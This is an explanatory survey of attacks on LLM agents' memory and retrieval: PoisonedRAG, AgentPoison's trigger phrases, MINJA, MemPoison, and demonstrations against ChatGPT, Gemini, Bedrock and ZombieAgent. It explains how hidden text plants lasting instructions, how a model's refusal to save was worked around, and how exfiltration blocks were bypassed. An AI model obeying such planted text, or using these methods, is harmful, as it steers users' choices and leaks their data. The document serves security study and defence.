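AgentDojo's programs check for an action that the user clearly didn't want. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues noticed a harder case, in which text in a hotel's listing makes the agent recommend that hotel every time. Every tool call looks normal, and the user makes the booking willingly.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks. The attacker is a provider that controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the user. The text instructs the agent to favour the product, connect it with any information the agent has about the user's needs, and offer help with next steps. Suppose Dana, a vegetarian, asks her assistant for a restaurant. The restaurant's page can't mention her diet because its owner doesn't know her. But the assistant has information about her diet and can use it to argue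 for the restaurant, without that information ever leaving the assistant.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the assistant in three simulated environments and had six other model set-ups play the user. The assistant could make one proposal per episode, and the attack succeeded only if the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product. Some users would have chosen it anyway, so the researchers ran each case again with neutral text from the provider and measured the difference. Averaged over the six simulated users, the attack raised the product's selection rate by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

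These figures are increases over a baseline, so they can't be compared directly with attack success rates. The product always met the user's main requirements, even when it was worse or more expensive than the alternatives, and language models may be easier to persuade than real customers. Still, the experiment measures a harm that a check for forbidden tool calls would miss. In longer conversations, the agent could keep pursuing the provider's aim after the simulated user objected, adapting its arguments to the objection.

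### Harm after the task ends

All these tests measure harm within one task or conversation. In AgentDojo, the scoring programs run when the agent finishes the user's task, and the next test starts afresh. Suppose Dana only asks for a summary of the restaurant's email containing the false bank account number, and her assistant saves that number for later use. If the attacker's goal is to receive money, the scoring program counts the attack as a failure because no transfer has occurred, even though Dana's deposit could still go to the attacker when she pays it.

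Let $T$ be the interaction in which the harm occurs, counting the one in which the agent first reads the hostile text as 1. A standard injection test estimates $\Pr(T = 1)$. A sleeper attack, which stores its payload in one interaction and does its harm in a later one, has $T \geq 2$. An agent could have an attack success rate of zero in AgentDojo and still be vulnerable to text that it stores, because the test doesn't distinguish an agent that ignored the text from one that saved it.

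Chu surveyed research published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, though one person did all the sorting. Later benchmarks have begun to cover these attacks, including *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, which compares immediate and delayed harm.

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that makes the agent select the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, so an agent asked to summarise email would have no tool for sending it. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. They pointed out, however, that if the user gave the agent several tasks without clearing its context, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for a task that required the tools the attack needed. AgentDojo didn't test that situation, so an agent that obeyed and waited would have received the same score as one that ignored the instruction.

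## AgentPoison: poisoned records that a chosen phrase retrieves

An attacker who plants text in a retrieval store doesn't run the search and usually can't see the query, so they have to write text that the right query will retrieve. Researchers first wrote such text for questions that the attacker had picked in advance. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, uses a chosen phrase instead. After the attacker plants a few records, a query containing the phrase tends to retrieve them, whatever else it is about.

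### One question, five planted texts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering questions with the help of a retrieval store. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked RAG systems by adding false texts to the document collection. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can't read the collection or query the system's model, but can add texts, for example by editing Wikipedia pages that the collection draws on.

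A planted text must resemble the question closely enough to rank among the k texts that the search returns (the retrieval condition) and, once in the context, lead the model to give the false answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question matches it very well but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that matches the question and one that states the falsehood. In the simplest version, the matching part is the question itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the system uses.

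Their tests on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, show what each part contributes. The system retrieved five texts per question, and the attacker had planted five.

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | Model gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The collection held about 2.7 million genuine texts. On two other question sets, with collections of 5.2 and 8.8 million, the full attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time. These figures are for PaLM 2, a Google model of that period. The set-up favoured the attacker because the five planted texts could fill all five places in the context. When the system retrieved more than five texts, genuine ones were included too and the success rate fell. The rate was also lower, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets, against an agent that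 chose its own searches and could run several before answering. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one planted text per question.

The attacker doesn't have to guess a question's exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. But each target question needs its own planted text, so an attacker who wanted to affect everything Dana asks would have to predict all her questions.

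### A phrase with its own region

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentPoison to attack agents that learn from stored examples. Each record in such an agent's memory pairs an earlier query with its solution. For a new query, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar queries and adds them to the context as worked examples. The model then tends to solve the new problem the same way.

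The attacker plants a few records. In each, the attacker adds a short phrase to an ordinary query and pairs it with a solution that leads to a harmful action. When a later query contains the phrase, the search returns the planted records and the model imitates them. Otherwise, the search returns genuine records and the agent behaves normally. The phrase is a selective trigger, meaning that the attacker chooses it and it rarely occurs by chance. It works much like the trigger of a weight backdoor, except that the attacker doesn't modify the model.

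Not every rare phrase would work. An embedding represents the whole text, so a question about flights with a few odd words in it may still get a vector close to other questions about flights. Chen and colleagues looked for a phrase that dominates the embedding of any query containing it. They scored each candidate phrase $x$ on a sample of $m$ ordinary queries $q_1, \dots, q_m$. Let $E(q_j \oplus x)$ be the vector of query $q_j$ with the phrase inserted, and let $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be the centres of the clusters that genuine queries form in the store. The uniqueness term is

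$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert E(q_j \oplus x) - c_n\rVert.$$

This is the average distance between queries with the phrase and the genuine clusters, with a minus sign so that a greater distance gives a lower score. The compactness term is

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert E(q_j \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x)\rVert,$$

where $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average vector of the queries with the phrase. It is low when those queries lie close together. The researchers looked for a phrase that minimises $L_{\text{uni}} + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of compactness. They also required that the planted examples make the model produce the harmful action and that the phrase read naturally in a query.

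The Oslo example shows why both terms matter. Its first coordinate stands for travel and its second for money, so suppose Dana's genuine records cluster around (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker inserts a phrase into an ordinary query and stores the altered query in a planted record. Later, the Oslo question arrives with the same phrase. The table lists scores for three invented phrases on these two queries, with $\lambda = 1$.

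| Effect of the phrase | Planted record | Oslo question with phrase | $L_{\text{uni}}$ | $L_{\text{cpt}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends in | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.76 | 0.14 | −0.62 |
| Scatters | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1.71 | 0.71 | −1.00 |
| Gathers | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.84 | 0.14 | −1.70 |

The phrase that blends in leaves the planted record at (0.8, 0.6), the same vector as the Oslo question without any phrase. Dana would retrieve the record by asking normally, and its effects could reveal the attack. The phrase that scatters queries moves them away from the genuine records, but in different directions. The Oslo question then has a similarity of 0 to both the planted record and the genuine record about aisle seats.

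The phrase that gathers has the lowest sum. Adding it to the Oslo question raises the question's similarity to the planted record from −1, the lowest possible value, to 0.96. The question's similarity to every genuine record is then negative. Real embeddings rarely separate this neatly, but the attack has the same aim with them.

### What "above 80%" measures

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, a ReAct agent answers questions from the StrategyQA benchmark, and EHRAgent works with electronic health records.

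| Agent | Records in store | Planted records | Planted share | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | Sudden stop |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | Wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | Deletion of patient data |

The abstract reports an average success rate above 80% "on each agent" with a poison rate below 0.1%, but EHRAgent's share of planted records is almost three times that limit. EHRAgent originally had only four examples in memory. Nearly every attack worked on a memory that small, so the researchers added more examples to make the test harder.

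The 80% is the rate of successful retrieval. The paper's introduction gives 82% for retrieval and 63% for end-to-end success, while the results section gives 81.2% and 62.6%. Only the end-to-end rate counts harmful outcomes. The ReAct agent's retrieval rates were also below 80%, at between 58% and 67%. However, Chen and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful only if every returned record was planted, and a run with only some planted records could still end in harm.

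Even the 63% probably overstates the attack's effect, because the ReAct agent often gave wrong answers anyway. With LLaMA 3 and one of the two retrievers, it answered only 51% of questions correctly before the attack. In the same set-up, a rival attack, BadChain, achieved full retrieval in 1.2% of tests and never produced the attacker's intended reasoning. It still scored 45.1% on end-to-end success, presumably because the agent's ordinary mistakes counted as successes. AgentPoison scored 72.5%, so its contribution there may have been closer to 27 percentage points. AgentPoison also caused the deletion of patient data in 54% to 69% of tests, which is a more specific outcome than a wrong answer.

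Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on queries without the phrase fell by an average of only 0.74%. The change ranged from a fall of 4.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3 across set-ups, so some of the differences may be noise. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the store had been poisoned.

Inspecting the records might not have helped either. For Agent-Driver, the researchers chose genuine examples in which stopping was the right decision and changed them only by adding the phrase. When the search returned only these examples, the model could learn to associate the phrase with stopping, even though no single record recommended a bad manoeuvre.

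### The embedder and the phrase

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store and has full access to the embedding model when choosing the phrase, and that queries already contain the phrase. Access to the embedding model turned out to be the least demanding requirement, because a phrase chosen with one model usually worked on others, including an OpenAI model that the researchers could use only through its API. Phrases transferred best between models trained in similar ways.

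Wang, Yang and colleagues (*MemPoison*, 2026) tested a successor to AgentPoison on eight embedding models. Their phrases also transferred between many pairs of models, though less well on aMPNet. Attacks tended to succeed more often on models that give even unrelated texts similar vectors. A system that combines embeddings with keyword search might be harder to attack, but they didn't test one.

The phrase is a more serious obstacle. If a planted record is in the store, the chance that a given query leads to harm is roughly

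$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \approx \Pr(\text{phrase in query}) \times \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{phrase in query}).$$

Chen and colleagues inserted the phrase into every attacked query, so their 62.6% estimates only the second factor. If an attacker could get the phrase into 1% of a victim's queries, the same rate would mean harm in about 0.6% of all the victim's queries. When GPT-3.5 reworded the phrase but kept its meaning, end-to-end success was still between 50% and 58%. But Dana is unlikely to type anything like the phrase by accident, so the poisoned record may never take effect.

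An attacker with their own access to the agent could type the phrase themselves, which makes sense if the harm falls on someone else, as when a hospital agent deletes a patient's data. To get the phrase into another user's queries, Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page or document that the user asks the agent to summarise. They also suggest choosing a phrase that suits the victim's habits. They didn't measure how often either idea works, because the test queries in their experiments already contained the phrase.

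An attacker who can hide the phrase in a document could instead hide the whole instruction there, as in an ordinary indirect injection. One possible advantage of hiding only the phrase is that it contains no command, so a filter that checks for commands may let it through.

### Planting records without write access

Chen and colleagues justify their assumption that the attacker has write access by pointing to agents that use an outside retrieval service or an unverified source such as Wikipedia. A private agent memory is harder to reach. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker can still add poisoned records to it by asking the agent questions, an attack they named MINJA, provided that all users share one memory.

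In their medical example, the attacker wants the agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A.

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use patient B's data.
2. The agent accepts the explanation, and the system stores the question together with the agent's reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and repeats the false reasoning.
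4. After several rounds, the explanation is gone. The store now holds a normal question about patient A, followed by reasoning that leads to patient B.
5. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this record and may return the wrong prescription.

The attacker never accesses the memory store directly, because the agent itself writes the harmful reasoning there. The victim doesn't need to use a special phrase either, because the trigger is the patient's identifier, which the question would include anyway. But the attack affects only queries about the chosen patient.

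Across a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, as did 76.8% of the victims' later queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0% for one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. However, the agents' memories were small. The medical agent began with four records, and the researchers then mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, so at least a fifth of its memory came from the attacker. With 100 ordinary queries instead of 25, success on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on another set and for the shopping agent.

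Separate memories for each user would block this route unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Dong and colleagues regard such a takeover as more realistic than access to the system, but it is still much harder than asking a question. They also tried screening queries with GPT-4o. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one set of records but none in the shop. A general prompt caught more kinds of attack but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the same records.

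*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits an agent's tendency to repeat what worked before. The attacker supplies a README, the file that usually introduces a software project, with code that builds a memory store. The store holds genuine-looking examples and a few harmful ones, all labelled as successful. The harmful examples use methods such as skipping data checks or running scripts from the internet. When a user later gives the agent a similar task, the agent retrieves these supposed successes and may copy them.

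MemoryGraft needs no chosen phrase or named victim because common tasks retrieve the false experiences. Srivastava and He tested it on MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, an agent that combines the top results of a keyword search and a vector search, so a false experience has to rank highly in only one of them. They report that a small number of planted records made up a large fraction of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks.

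But the attack depends on the agent running code that it finds in documentation. An attacker who can get code to run may be able to steal files or install programs directly, without using the memory. MemoryGraft does add persistence, since the false experiences remain after the README is gone and can affect other users who share the store. Its results are less relevant to agents that only read documents. *Hidden in Memory* studies that case, in which the user opens a document that leads the assistant to save a false memory.

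### Records that survive extraction

Mem0 and similar memory systems extract facts from a conversation and rewrite them before saving them. Wang and colleagues found that this processing defeats most earlier attacks. An extractor may discard AgentPoison's phrase as irrelevant, or save the phrase and the harmful content as separate memories. It may also reword the phrase, so a later query no longer matches it. Extraction can also break up MINJA's chain of reasoning that leads from one patient to the other.

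MemPoison's records are designed to survive this. The attacker puts the phrase and the harmful content in one sentence whose parts depend on each other, so the extractor is more likely to keep them together. The phrase also resembles a name, because models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. As in AgentPoison, the attacker chooses a phrase that makes queries containing it cluster in a separate region of the embedding space.

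Wang and colleagues compared the three attacks on a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 genuine memories. The table gives the range of end-to-end success rates across these agents. A-Mem and LangMem are two other systems that process text before storing it.

| Storage | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
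| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

This comparison favours MemPoison. Its developers ran all the tests and by default planted one record per attack, whereas MINJA normally relies on many. They also had to adapt AgentPoison, which writes directly to the store, to work through conversation. The fall in AgentPoison's success between word-for-word storage and Mem0 is stronger evidence because the attack is the same in both rows. We can therefore infer little from AgentPoison's original results about a system that rewrites what it saves.

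The MemPoison attack still succeeded in 90% to 95% of tests after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated or forgot records.

Wang and colleagues then tried the attack on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent with long-term memory. They used the normal chat interface to present a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. In a new session, they asked medical questions containing the phrase.

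| Model in Hermes Agent | Record stored | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was far more vulnerable in an earlier test, where the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In that test, a separate memory system decided what to store and the model only answered questions. In Hermes Agent, the same model helps decide what to save, and it usually kept the recommendation out of memory. Wang and colleagues infer that safety training protects better when a model chooses what to store than when it uses what it retrieves. But the two tests differed in more than the model's role, and the Hermes payload was openly harmful advice. A model would have less reason to refuse to save a plausible false detail, such as the wrong account number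 in the restaurant's email.

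## ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock: memory attacks shown on real products

Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes Agent by talking to it as its user. A stranger can't talk to Dana's assistant that way, so planting something in its memory requires a document or web page that she asks the assistant to read. In 2024 and 2025, security researchers showed that this could work on products from OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

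### ChatGPT: entries that every new chat loads

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, and free and paying users had it by September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Johann Rehberger examined the feature that May in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The model saved facts by calling a memory tool, and the application added them to the system instructions of later chats. A planted memory therefore reached every new chat, whatever its subject, whereas an AgentPoison record reaches the model only when a query retrieves it.

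Rehberger tried to plant false memories in ChatGPT through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image both worked. ChatGPT read the hostile web page but at first refused to call the memory tool. He found two workarounds, one that had worked "at least 2-3 times" when he wrote and another he called "flaky". Hostile content could plant dozens of memories at once or delete all the existing ones. A "Memory updated" notice appeared each time, and users could click on it to see what had changed. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability.

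These memories could misinform the user, but they didn't send anything to the attacker. In June, Rehberger reported an attack that did, which he named SpAIware and described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user asked ChatGPT's Mac app to read a website or document containing the attacker's instruction, the model saved that instruction as a memory. In every later chat, it followed the instruction and sent the attacker the conversation in the web address of an invisible image, as EchoLeak did.

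Unlike EchoLeak, SpAIware was a sleeper attack, and it could keep leaking data for months after a single visit to a web page. Any new conversation could activate it, so it didn't need a selective trigger.

OpenAI had introduced a check for unsafe web addresses in December 2023, but it ran in the user's app rather than on OpenAI's servers, and the iPhone, Mac and Android apps lacked it. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. The fix blocked only the route for sending data out. Rehberger pointed out that a website or document could still make ChatGPT save memories. This followed from the design decision to let the model call its memory tool while reading a stranger's text.

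Some memory attacks do harm without sending any data out. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT refuse every request in every chat until the user found and deleted the entry.

### Gemini: a save that waits for the user's reply

Google had anticipated part of this problem. When Rehberger tested its assistant in late 2023, the assistant would not open the user's email or documents in the same turn in which it read untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* shows that the hostile text could instead leave an instruction in the conversation, and the assistant would open them when the user next typed something. Rehberger called this delayed tool invocation.

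In February 2025, Rehberger used the same method to alter Gemini's memory, as described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end its summary with an offer to say more and an instruction to save false personal details once the user replied. Both agreement and refusal counted as replies, so almost any short answer would trigger the save. After Rehberger answered, Gemini called its memory tool, and when he later asked his age, it gave the false one.

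This attack has two triggers. The user's reply causes the chatbot to save the memory, and a later question on the same subject triggers the harm. The attacker chose the first trigger, but it isn't selective, because people often say "yes" and "no" to chatbots.

Google's rule failed because it covered only the current turn. By the second turn, the latest message came from the user, but the attacker's instruction was still in the context. Rehberger recommends that once untrusted text has entered a chat, the assistant should ask the user before it uses any sensitive tool. This would close the gap but be less convenient. If Dana uploaded one supplier's brochure, she would have to approve every memory for the rest of that chat. Covering only the current turn was a fixable mistake, but Google needed a rule because the model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other people's.

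Rehberger reports that Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact. That rating is reasonable for the demonstration, in which the false details were harmless and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved them, but a false bank account number would be more serious. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later argued that people often underrate such risks. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini-powered assistants and included permanent memory poisoning among their five classes of threat. Rehberger said he would update his post if Google changed anything, and by February 2026 he had noted no fix.

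### Amazon Bedrock: from web page to system instructions

ChatGPT and Gemini saved memories through a tool call. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents, instead made a separate model call when a session ended to summarise it, and stored the summary as the agent's memory. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developers have to switch this feature on, and the service keeps memories for 30 days by default, which developers can extend to up to 365.

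In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that text from a web page could get through this step. The team built a travel assistant that could read websites and book, look up and cancel trips. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. If Dana were its user, the attack would go as follows.

1. The attacker publishes a guide to national parks with hidden text below it, and persuades Dana to give the link to her assistant.
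2. The assistant fetches the page. The tool result, including the hidden text, enters the context.
3. The assistant answers Dana's question about the parks. The answer contains nothing suspicious, because the hidden text has nothing to do with her question.
4. Dana closes the session, or it times out. Bedrock gives a model the whole conversation, including the tool result, and asks it to list the user's goals and the assistant's actions.
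5. The model writes an accurate summary but adds the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. Bedrock saves all of it.
6. Days later, Dana starts a new session. Bedrock places the saved summary in the new session's system instructions.
7. Dana books a flight. The assistant makes the booking, then puts the details into a web address on the attacker's server and opens it with its web-reading tool. Dana sees only a normal confirmation.

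The attacker wrote the hidden text for the model run at step 4, not for the conversation at step 2. The text imitated the format of the summarising prompt, so the model mistook part of the page for the developer's guidelines and kept it, although summarising should discard irrelevant material. AgentPoison failed against Mem0's extraction because it was not designed to pass through it, whereas Unit 42 knew Bedrock's default prompt and wrote the hidden text to fit it. That prompt also included an instruction never to leave out a detail of the conversation.

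Between steps 2 and 6, the attacker's text also moved from a tool result into the system instructions, which the model treats as more authoritative. By then the assistant no longer needed the web page, so taking it down would not have helped Dana. Giving each user a separate memory, which would have stopped MINJA, did not help either, because Dana's own session had written the record.

In the notation of *Hidden in Memory*, the summariser is the writer $W$. The retriever $R$ returns whatever Bedrock has kept, so the chance that a stored payload reaches a later session is close to 1 until it expires. The default prompt includes the summariser's earlier summaries and an instruction to record the details of the assistant's actions. The summariser could copy a planted instruction, or the request it caused, into newer summaries, where it would remain after the original expires. Unit 42 doesn't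 report testing this.

Unit 42's introduction describes the harm as theft of the user's conversation history, but in the recorded run the assistant sent only booking details. The same route could carry more data.

The service worked as designed when it fetched a page, summarised a conversation and reloaded the summary. Unit 42 therefore says that the attack is "not a vulnerability in the Amazon Bedrock platform" and attributes it to the general problem of prompt injection. Amazon replied that customers could easily reduce the risk by switching on existing protections, in particular Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that can look for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off. It accepts that they can stop this attack but reports no results with them on. It also recommends checking whether the user's input is safe, but Dana's input was only a request to read a link.

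A filter also has to be applied at the right point. According to the AWS security blog, Guardrails check a model's inputs and outputs, while tool calls happen outside that boundary. The hostile page still passes through the model at steps 3 and 5, so Guardrails might catch it there. Later AWS guidance for companies that build agents includes filtering what an agent writes to memory.

### ZombieAgent: a memory that points to an email

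By September 2025, ChatGPT could connect to Gmail, Google Drive and other services, so a planted memory could reach far more than the current chat. After the ShadowLeak attack on its Deep Research agent, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so an injected instruction could not add private data to one. OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after using a connected service, and from opening an attacker's web address stored in memory.

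In *ZombieAgent*, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware describes how he got past all of these. (The academic paper *Zombie Agents* is a different work.) The victim shared a file with ChatGPT, and text in the file made the model save two rules. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared.

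OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after a connected service, but not from using a connected service after memory. In a new chat, ChatGPT could read the planted rules first and then open Gmail. The web addresses were in the email, so the restriction on addresses in memory didn't apply. Babo also found a way to leak data without altering an address. Radware doesn't explain how the second planted rule could keep saving information in a chat that had already opened Gmail, since the block on using memory after a connected service should have prevented this.

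Because the memory only pointed to an email, an attacker could presumably give ChatGPT new instructions by sending another email with the same subject line, without touching the memory again. In another of Babo's demonstrations, which involved no leak, altered records of a user's medical history led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Radware claimed more in its publicity than its research showed. Its announcement (Radware, 2026) says a single email could start a lasting campaign and stresses that the victim need not click on anything. In Babo's account, the email attack was a one-time theft, and the lasting version required the user to share a file. The announcement also quotes a Radware executive as saying that attackers were already exploiting this blind spot, but it describes no victim, and its legal notice lists the executive's sentence as an example of a "forward-looking" statement.

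OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after Babo's first report. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* noted that Radware didn't say how. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a defence that may be related, although it doesn't mention ZombieAgent. ChatGPT automatically opens a web address only if OpenAI's crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it tries another site or asks the user.

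This rule applies regardless of the injected text. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls it a significant improvement, but adds that small leaks remain possible and that the defence doesn't address prompt injection itself. The gaps Babo found were specific mistakes in OpenAI's rules. But a shared file could write to memory for the same reason as in 2024, and a check on web addresses would not have protected the user with the false medical history.

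### Successes without a count of failures

In all these reports, the researchers worked on their attacks until they succeeded. Rehberger's SpAIware text stopped working in July 2024, and he had to find another version for his video. He doesn't say how many versions failed. Unit 42 shows one successful attack chain on one model, with the optional protections off. Palo Alto Networks and Radware sell products that defend against such attacks, and both recommend their own products in their reports.

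Only Radware gives a success rate. Its timeline mentions a "100% success rate" for an improved version of the attack, but not the number of trials. Five successes in five independent trials would be compatible with a true rate as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level, and twenty in twenty would be compatible with a rate as low as about 86%. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack, so it has worked for someone other than its inventor.

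The products have also changed. OpenAI has fixed the leaks used in SpAIware and ZombieAgent. Amazon has closed the Bedrock service to new customers, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, though existing customers can still use it. Measuring how often more recent assistants save a stranger's text requires repeated trials such as those in *Hidden in Memory*.

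## Hidden in Memory: a false memory written, retrieved and used

In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues ran trials of this kind on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a shared file. The attacker can't read or edit the assistant's memory, doesn't know how it works, and takes no part in the later conversation where the harm occurs. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false statement about the user, for example that she prefers a certain brand or wants every exported file uploaded to a certain address.

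### Three conditions and one template

Let $w$ equal 1 if the system writes the false memory and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r$ and $u$ record in the same way whether a later request retrieves the memory and whether the response reflects it. In this notation, which is simpler than that of Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker wants to maximise the average of the product,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \times r \times u\,].$$

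The product is zero if any factor is zero, so an assistant that saves every hostile memory does no harm if it never retrieves or uses one. The researchers wanted a template that an attacker could reuse with a different false memory each time, so they averaged over many documents, false memories and later requests.

An automated search produced the template. One model proposed wordings, a practice target read documents containing them, and a critic explained why the unsuccessful ones failed. The practice target, GLM-4.7-Flash, wasn't among the six models in the main test. Two older Claude models were then used as the final filter, so the template was selected partly because it worked on Claude.

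In an optional step, another model reworded each false memory to bring its embedding closer to questions that a user might ask, while a judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. An ordinary question on the right subject should be enough to retrieve the memory, whereas AgentPoison needed the victim's query to contain a special phrase.

The main test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court rulings, patents, emails and computer code, and each came with a question a user might ask about it. Of the false memories, 500 concerned what the assistant says, and covered brands, political views and invented personal facts, such as a debt or a diagnosis. The other 200 concerned what an agent does, such as copying backups to the attacker's storage, dropping a liability clause from job offers, or setting an alarm to go off after 50 failed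 logins instead of 5.

The researchers then wrote later tasks for 400 of these memories, half of them on a related subject and half on an unrelated one. The behavioural tests were conversations with three to six user turns. The action tests ran in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

### Which systems saved the memory

The table gives the share of documents that led the system to save the attacker's memory. A language model judged whether the saved text kept the intended meaning, so an unrelated memory didn't count.

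| Model | Behaviour, memory tool | Behaviour, separate manager | Action, memory tool | Action, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

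GPT-5.5 would have seemed much more resistant if the researchers had tested only a weaker attack. When they put the false statement in an invented customer review instead of their template, GPT-5.5 with a memory tool saved only 4.2% of the behavioural memories, while DeepSeek still saved 79.0%.

With a memory tool, the model that reads the document also decides what to save. The separate manager in these tests read only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so it could save the attacker's text only if that text got into the answer. A separate manager is harder to police, but this extra step lowered the write rate for every model.

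The researchers replayed the same conversations through five manager models, and the share of attacks that ended in a saved memory ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The figures in the table come from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the highest rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best. In the tool-based tests where it saved nothing, it explicitly refused in 42% of the behavioural cases and 61% of the action cases, and sometimes warned the user about an instruction hidden in the document. The other models usually just answered the user's question. In some reasoning traces, Kimi and GPT-5.5 identified the hostile text but did not mention it in the answer. A user who gets no warning may pass the same document to a colleague or another assistant.

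Whether Claude saved a false memory depended on the source of the request as well as its content. In a separate test, the user asked directly for each false memory to be saved. Sonnet 4.6 saved 56.5% of the action memories this way, against 6.5% when the request came from a document. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, saving 81.0% at the user's request and 97.0% from a document, so the attacker's template was more effective on it than a plain request from the user.

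### How much depends on the surrounding software

Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed how each company's product presents documents, memories and memory tools to its model. They relied partly on leaked system instructions, so the reconstructions may contain errors. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when they moved it from the ChatGPT-style set-up to those modelled on Claude and Gemini. Claude stayed comparatively resistant to action memories even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training also matters. The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 therefore applies to that model in one reconstruction of ChatGPT.

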